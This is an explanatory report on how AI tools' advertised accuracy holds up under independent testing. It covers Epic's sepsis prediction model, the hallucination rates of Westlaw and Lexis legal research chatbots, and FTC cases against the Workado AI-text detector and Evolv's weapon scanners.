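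The Epic model's performance also varied between hospitals. Its AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study from June 2026. Some of that range comes from differences in method, but when researchers later ran the original model at four health systems using a single method, its AUC still varied from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals that produced them, but a buyer could not tell whether its own hospital was more like those or more like Michigan.

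### Predictions that come after the doctor has acted

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing problem using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They suspected that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions, a problem researchers call label leakage. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders antibiotics. The treatment enters the health record and raises the patient's score, and an hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that compares the score with the time of onset then counts the score as an early warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

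To measure the effect, they calculated the model's results three times on the same stays, changing only which predictions counted. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had begun to act. For each stay, they used the highest score up to the cut-off and kept the alert threshold at six.

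| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A seller and a critic could truthfully quote AUCs as far apart as 0.87 and 0.47 for this model. In the last row, which is the most relevant to a hospital that wants early warning, about 5% of the model's alerts were correct, about the same share as if staff had picked patients at random.

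The result in the second row is close to the 0.63 that Wong, Otles and colleagues found, but it is weak confirmation because both teams studied the same hospital over overlapping periods. Many of the patients were therefore the same.

The last row may somewhat understate the model's performance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians acted before the patient met the criteria, often within hours of admission, so the model had less data. The typical record held 22 orders when clinicians acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Using each patient's highest score also tends to give higher scores to patients with long stays, because they have more predictions. A patient without sepsis might have had days of scores, while a patient with sepsis had only a few hours of them.

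Kamran and colleagues partly dealt with this by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information on what doctors had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only the earlier predictions. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop in Epic's AUC therefore seems to come from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest is consistent with the suspicion that its model relied on doctors' decisions.

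### Epic's reply and the redesigned model

Epic answered that such accuracy studies miss the benefit to patients. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its positive effect on outcomes. An inaccurate alert can help if it prompts a nurse to check a patient whom nobody has looked at for hours. The evidence of benefit is mixed, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found that sepsis patients got antibiotics no faster.

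By then Epic had changed the model. It released version 2 in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study from April 2026. The new version combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and defines sepsis using Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Epic also lets hospitals train it on their own past patients.

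Andrew Wong also worked on the largest independent test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the other results at that threshold.

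| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 outperformed the original at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the patients flagged by the old model had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. Epic's own AUCs for version 2, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86. Three of the four health systems matched or exceeded that range and Michigan fell just short, so this time the results supported Epic's figures. Epic gave those figures to the researchers in a video meeting in February 2025, rather than in a publication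 that other buyers could consult.

The new model also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is a large improvement on the original model's 0.47, although the two results are not directly comparable because Kamran and colleagues used a different method.

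Results still vary widely between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have far more false alarms or missed cases than it expected. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than OHSU's because sepsis was much rarer there. The model did worst at the two sites that each consisted of a single large referral hospital, which treat more complex patients. Sepsis that begins in hospital also seems harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

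The 60% in the table is high because of which patients were counted. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a usable score existed. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but a hospital that planned its staffing around 60% would find that the model caught a smaller share of cases than it expected.

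The results also depend on how the tester counts alerts. The table counts each patient once, but someone using each score as it arrives to predict sepsis in the next 12 hours would have to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one correct warning. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make an alert more likely to be right.

Two features of the study probably favour version 2. All four health systems had trained it on their own patients, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs at a hospital that uses it as delivered. Version 2 was also sending live alerts while the old version ran silently. A live alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The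 researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was not large. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Independent researchers had repeatedly found that the original performed poorly, and its replacement had been available for nearly three years.

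### What the label tells a hospital

The US government has given hospitals a more direct way to learn about a model's limits than reading medical journals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. This set of information is often called a model card or a nutrition label.

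A tool's label must state its developer, funding source, output, intended uses and unsuitable uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association. The label must also describe the training and testing data in plain language and note whether the tool uses demographic data. Other entries cover known risks, validation, performance and maintenance. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applies to tools that another company built if the software developer supplies them as part of its product.

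Outside government, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, offers a voluntary model card with a similar purpose. Developers fill it in themselves, as they do with the federal label.

Such a label would have helped a hospital considering the original sepsis model, because its staff could have seen that the training data came from elsewhere and asked how Epic had defined a case. But a performance figure on a label comes from the places where the developer tested the model. A hospital cannot use it to work out how many of its own alerts will be correct, since that depends on the threshold it chooses and on how common sepsis is among its patients. The original model's AUC of 0.87 would have been a truthful entry, but an AUC means little unless the label also explains which predictions counted.

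### The end of the federal requirement

On 29 December 2025 ONC proposed cutting back the certification programme, and it took comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and all of the model card requirements. Officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

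The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC dropped many of the other proposed cuts and removed only 14 criteria. It went ahead with the cut to model cards, so from 28 December 2026 developers will no longer have to provide the source attributes, which will have been compulsory for just under two years.

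The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, along with federal checks on how they watch for drift, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion in the title is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, so it does not show what the labels cost.

ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. It added that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, accepts the point about clinicians but replies that they were never the main readers. A large majority of public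 comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the labels served the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

That reply is persuasive, because a nurse responding to an alert at 3 a.m. has no time to read about training data, whereas a purchasing committee has weeks. ONC itself had encouraged the wrong test of the label's value. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Low use at the bedside is evidence against ONC's hope that clinicians would use the labels, but it does not show whether purchasing committees used them or made better decisions when they did.

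The argument that the FDA will take care of safety is weaker. According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools in health record software fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. The rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for those tools, but a model can treat every group equally and still be wrong most of the time.

### Testing at the hospital

Hospitals can still obtain the same information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require details of training data, validation and monitoring at purchase and again with each update. Large health systems probably have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not.

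Hospitals still need to test a model locally when they have a contract. Citing a 2025 study by Nong and others of how US hospitals evaluate AI, Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. They advise hospitals to test the model locally, silence repeat alerts and have staff such as bedside nurses screen the remaining alerts.

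A small hospital needs a long time to collect enough sepsis cases to test the model. Across the four health systems, 3.3% of visits involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would need about 6,000 visits to collect 200 cases, and even then an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Emory's six hospitals recorded more than 54,000 visits in two months, but a hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need about seven months to reach 6,000. By then it might have a new version of the model to test.

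A hospital can test the model most cleanly by running it silently, with alerts hidden from staff, and comparing its scores with what happens to patients. This is easy before the hospital starts using the alert and much harder afterwards. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently because their staff already depended on the alerts for patient care.

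## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

American lawyers look up cases and statutes mainly in two paid databases, Westlaw from Thomson Reuters and Lexis from LexisNexis. In late 2023 both companies began selling chatbots that use these databases to answer legal questions. They told lawyers that the chatbots avoided hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present as fact.

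The legal vendors published no test results, whereas Epic had given hospitals performance figures for its sepsis model. The vendors also did not agree on what counted as a hallucination. A team led by Stanford University tested the products in 2024 and found that between one in six and one in three answers contained a hallucination. Many of those answers would not have counted as hallucinations under LexisNexis's narrower definition.

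### From question to answer

The chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. When a lawyer types a question, a search program picks passages from the database that seem relevant. The tool sends these passages with the question to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. The model can therefore draw on the passages as well as its training, whereas a chatbot without search has only its training.

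Either step can go wrong. The search may return a passage that matches the wording of the query but comes from the wrong state, or from a case that a higher court has since overruled. The model may then present a losing party's argument as the court's decision.

LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", and one of its executives said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* and found no clear evidence to support any of them.

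### The Stanford test

The researchers compiled 202 questions, 40 of them copied word for word from existing sets. They registered the questions publicly before testing so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look worst. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 each contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

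Between March and May 2024, the team put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the team tested GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, without a database. People with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. An extra marker, who had seen only the written rules, agreed with the original marks on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

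| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools, so retrieval probably helped. But a tool can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. The researchers marked refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that cited no sources. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions. If incomplete answers are excluded for all three tools, nearly half of its answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as for Westlaw and more than twice the share for Lexis+ AI. When the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, answered directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than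 GPT-4.

Westlaw's long answers also raised its failure rate, because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have failed instead of 17%. On that rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap between the two products. Long answers still make more work for a lawyer, who has to check every statement.

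### Two ways to count the same answer

LexisNexis's promise meant only that each linked citation led to a real document, and the company later said that its promise was "not perfection". At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for any plausible answer that was completely false.

Magesh and colleagues first checked whether each answer was correct, meaning that it was relevant and contained no false information. If it was, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that the sources it cited supported its main statements. For example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

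One Lexis+ AI answer shows how much the two counts can differ. It said that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search the car for it without a warrant. It relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, but it overturned *Arturo D.* The answer has one linked citation and no hallucinations by LexisNexis's count, but the study counts it as a hallucination because it presents an overturned rule as current law.

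Citations to real laws that don't support the claim can be far more common than citations to invented laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models that produced 5,140 numbered legal citations. Only 1.6% of the citations referred to a nonexistent law, but another 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. A seller who counted only invented laws could advertise these citations as 98% free of hallucinations, even though only about half were correct.

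Two accurate hallucination rates for the same answers can also differ because one counts individual claims and the other counts whole answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight experimental retrieval systems. When one system built on GPT-5 answered questions about the EU's data protection law, 5.6% of its claims lacked support in the evidence. Its answers contained nine or ten claims on average, and 36% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim.

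The study's definition suits lawyers better than LexisNexis's. A lawyer can discover with a quick search that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to learn that it does not support the claim. However, the study's definition is strict enough to treat an answer with one minor error the same as one that is wrong throughout, and the researchers accept that even an overruled case can be a useful place to start research.

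### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI was not designed for research into cases and statutes. Some lawyers agreed, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

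The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the right product, AI-Assisted Research, three times. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* says the company provided access in the days before publication, while the researchers say it did so afterwards. In the last week of May, the researchers ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research and added the results. It hallucinated about twice as often as the product they had tested first.

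LexisNexis used the first version of the study as advertising. In a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it said its product was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's. That was true of the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI, which declined most of the questions. Lexis+ AI was accurate only about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's research tool.

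Thomson Reuters also argued that tests should use realistic questions. Its own tests had shown accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Stanford's study found 42% accuracy for the same product.

Both figures could be right for different sets of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and they say their rates are not estimates for all the questions lawyers ask. The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises and also hallucinated on ordinary bar exam questions, so trick questions do not explain the poor results. Only the vendors know what their customers usually ask, so an outsider cannot check the 90%.

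The vendors' restrictions also kept the test small. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and between six and seven for Westlaw. That is precise enough to reject a claim of "nearly zero", but not to detect a modest improvement between versions.

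### Shared tests that vendors can leave

Vals AI, a US testing company, tried to avoid such disputes by getting each vendor's agreement before testing its product. Its first report on legal AI, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents. Thomson Reuters took part, as did the smaller companies Harvey, vLex and Vecflow. LexisNexis withdrew after an initial evaluation of its product, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

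Vals covered legal research in a separate report in October 2025, *VLAIR - Legal Research*. This time the results included neither market leader, only ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, and vendors have most reason to do so when they expect a bad result, so the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's products perform.

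Six large law firms helped supply 200 questions with model answers. For a human baseline, Vals had lawyers at a US firm answer the same questions over two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

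The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored between 78% and 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. The legal products outscored ChatGPT on sources by an average of six points.

The baseline is useful because a score of 78% might look poor without lawyers' scores on the same questions. But lawyers can lose marks for reasons that would matter less in practice. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits, largely because their answer was short and left out the exceptions. They had fewer scores of zero than the AI products and did better on four of the ten types of question. Neither the lawyers nor the products could ask a follow-up question, as a lawyer normally would. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*, a legal commentary, adds that most questions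 seemed to have a single direct answer, so the results may not carry over to more open-ended research.

Readers also cannot convert these scores into hallucination rates. Markers gave each answer zero to three points for accuracy, with two for a correct answer that had minor errors. An average of 80% could mean that one answer in five was completely wrong and the rest were perfect or, much better for a lawyer, that three in five had minor errors and the rest were perfect.

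Vendors soon used the results in advertising. Alexi announced that it had scored 80% for accuracy, against 71% for lawyers. ChatGPT also scored 80%. Alexi also advertised that ChatGPT failed to respond four times as often as its own product. Vals counted eight unanswered questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters used the February report, in which it took part, to promote its CoCounsel product.

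### How current tools perform

Vals AI has continued to test general models on legal questions. Its *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* reports that the best model scored 75% in October 2026 on 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. These scores don't show how well Westlaw's or Lexis's search works, so they give little help to a lawyer choosing between the two.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which tested features that Westlaw and Lexis+ AI sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with reference answers from lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI's got 64%.

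The two tools made opposite mistakes. Westlaw found 91% of the legal provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. It therefore had about the same overall accuracy as a tool that always answers "no". Lexis+ AI was right more often when it answered "yes", but it found only 29% of the provisions. It also changed half of its answers on a sample of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

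The government lawyers had made mistakes too. The researchers' own tool, STARA, appeared to report 181 provisions that did not exist, but 135 were real provisions that the lawyers had missed. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, because Westlaw alone had 596 apparent false positives to check. Only five of a sample of 47 were right, so most of the 596 were probably real errors.

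Two features of the study favour STARA. Some of the researchers had helped to build it. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information that the other tools received, although that limit is part of the product lawyers buy.

These results cover one feature and one area of law, so they do not show whether hallucination rates have fallen since 2024. Legal researchers still quote the 2024 rates because they have no newer ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), for example, gives the range of 17% to 33%, although LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the Stanford test.

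In *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*, Thomson Reuters now invites small law firms to "cite with confidence" using "Fiduciary-Grade AI". There is no agreed test for "fiduciary-grade", so the claim gives buyers less information and is harder to disprove than a claim that a product is free of hallucinations. Researchers could test the latter once they had a definition of "hallucination".

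### What court records can show

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a court fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such errors. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,203 by October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

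The number of cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others have prepared with AI. The count can rise as more people use the tools, even if the tools make fewer mistakes. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models did not exist or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best version in 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. That was still far lower than in 2023, when courts had recorded only a handful of cases.

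A low error rate per citation can still produce many faulty documents. If a brief has 20 citations and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.2% gives about a 22% chance of at least one bad citation, and a rate of 6.6% gives about a 74% chance.

The database also records only errors that a court noticed. An opposing lawyer can quickly find that a case does not exist, but may not notice that a real case says something different from what the filing claims. Court records therefore probably undercount the subtler errors that the Stanford researchers found in products sold to lawyers. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, one public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support their claims.

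The records also cannot show which product is safest. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers as of 12 October 2026, of which only 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often because more people use it.

The records do show that errors linked to specialist products reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that such errors can occur even when a trusted legal technology company backs the tool. In the same month, a federal court in California imposed a $2,500 penalty over three invented cases, which the database connects to LexisNexis's Protégé assistant. The entry does not show whether the tool had linked those citations to documents,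 and LexisNexis had promised only that linked citations would be correct.

To estimate the error rate in use, someone would have to draw a random sample of AI-assisted filings and read every case they cite.

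## Advertised accuracy figures that regulators challenged

Buyers of legal research software had to wait for academics to check the vendors' promises. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against a company that makes false or inadequately supported claims about how well its product works. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

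In 2024 and 2025 regulators challenged the advertised performance of a detector of AI-written text, a weapons scanner, a face recognition program and a program that summarises hospital records. All four companies settled, so the regulators' allegations were never tested in court.

### A figure from the wrong test

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text came from a person or from a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Most of its customers wrote marketing copy and wanted to find sentences that sounded machine-made, although the advertisements also mentioned professors grading essays. One advertisement presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector was "so good" that it would flag human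 writing that sounded robotic.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the figure came from an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had built a model to detect machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado used this model without adjusting it or testing it on the kind of text its customers would submit.

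The students had tested the model properly. They kept the test data separate from the training data, tried the model on academic and non-academic text, and published all the results together, where Workado could have read them. The 98.3% that Workado advertised was for academic text. On other text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

The 53% that the FTC called an "accuracy rate" when it announced the case is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it correctly identified (53.2%). One of the agency's directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which is too harsh. If the test set was half human and half AI, and the sensitivity and the 74.5% accuracy come from the same run, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have cleared only half. The advertised 98% was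 still far too high, but the FTC should have described the test result more carefully.

### What counts as evidence

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC treats an objective performance claim as deceptive if the seller lacked a proper basis for it. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" before it advertises how well a detector works. This means tests, studies or other expert work that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be good enough, plentiful enough and recent enough to show that the claim is true when considered alongside all other reliable evidence.

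Workado must also have the evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. A company that advertises a guessed figure has made an unsupported claim, even if a later test confirms the figure.

The evidence must also match the advertised use. This was Workado's main failing, because a sound test existed but did not cover that use. The order requires the company to record why it thinks its test data suit "the expected use cases". It must also keep the data, a record of their sources and mix of human and AI text, and an account of how it separated training and test material. Testing guides already recommend most of this.

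Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, which lasts 20 years, imposes no fine but requires the company to email its subscribers about the settlement.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The agency declined, saying that the rule on evidence already gave consumers substantial protection. It also rejected a request that Workado publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence behind any new claim. The final order omits that duty, although one clause still refers to it by name. Workado can therefore test its own product and show the results only to the FTC.

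### Evolv's two test reports

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that people walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects, and software flags those that might be weapons. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 US schools used the Express.

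In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4 gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3 in its public report, released in March 2022. Evolv called the centre a "trusted, fully independent third party" and the results "third party validation".

BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that, in a private version of the report, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 on large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. According to NBC 5 Chicago, the private report ran to 52 pages and the public one to 25. NBC gave a knife detection rate of 58%, which matches the BBC's figure. The trade publication IPVM, a persistent critic of Evolv, put the rate at 53%. With only 24 walk-throughs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40%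 to 75%, which is still far from detecting "all weapons".

Averaging hid the scanner's weakness in detecting knives. The testers had made eight assessments of weapons detection, but IPVM compared the two versions of the report and showed that the public one gave only their average, 2.7. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score also gave knife detection no more weight than a tablet icon that turns red when the connection fails, for which the scanner got full marks.

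IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how this came about, drawing on more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts. Evolv paid the centre for the test, around $20,000 according to two of IPVM's sources, and sponsored at least two conference luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. It drew up the scoring criteria with the centre and then worked through at least 14 drafts of the report. Using tracked changes, Evolv's staff deleted the 1.3 score and the finding that "knives were not consistently detected". The evaluators' recommendation of full transparency towards potential customers was also removed. The day before publication, Evolv's head of marketing asked the centre to delete a mediocre score for the audible alarm, but the centre kept it.

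The centre replied that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback, and that the evaluators approved any change to their comments. Its director added that such exercises lack the controls needed for validation, so its reports "are not research output or a validation of capabilities". That may be a fair defence of the centre, but it contradicts Evolv's use of the report.

Evolv said it had never asked for changes to scores, and that publishing the details would give attackers a blueprint. Customers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. A list of the knives that get through would help someone planning an attack, so the security argument has some force, but it cannot justify advertising that the scanner finds everything. A school that had seen only the public report also had no particular reason to ask for a private one.

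### What the FTC alleged against Evolv

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 on two counts. In the first, it alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that the false positive rate rose as high as 50% at higher settings. The second concerned the test report, which Evolv had advertised as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test and remove negative findings, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

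The experience of a school in Utica, New York, illustrates the trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. In October 2022 somebody carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner there and stabbed a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some and might require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that the system had by then become more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

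The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or "testing, or the results of any testing" without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more after trying the first ones. The FTC seems to have reasoned that these schools had seen for themselves how the scanners performed.

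Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told BBC News that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" (*US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*), which is hard to reconcile with the first count. In a statement, Evolv (2024) said it had always encouraged customers to test security technologies independently and to talk to other users. This is good advice, but schools that relied on the NCS4 report may have believed that someone had already done the testing.

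### No guns found in the subway

New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans over 30 days and recorded 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police found 12 knives and no guns.

If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms and about one in eleven was correct. At the same rate of false alarms per scan, a million scans would produce about 43,000. That rate, about 4.3%, is much lower than the 50% reported at the school in Utica, but the two are hard to compare. Pupils carry laptops, binders and water bottles, which the scanner often mistakes for weapons, and New York's police released their figures without the sensitivity setting.

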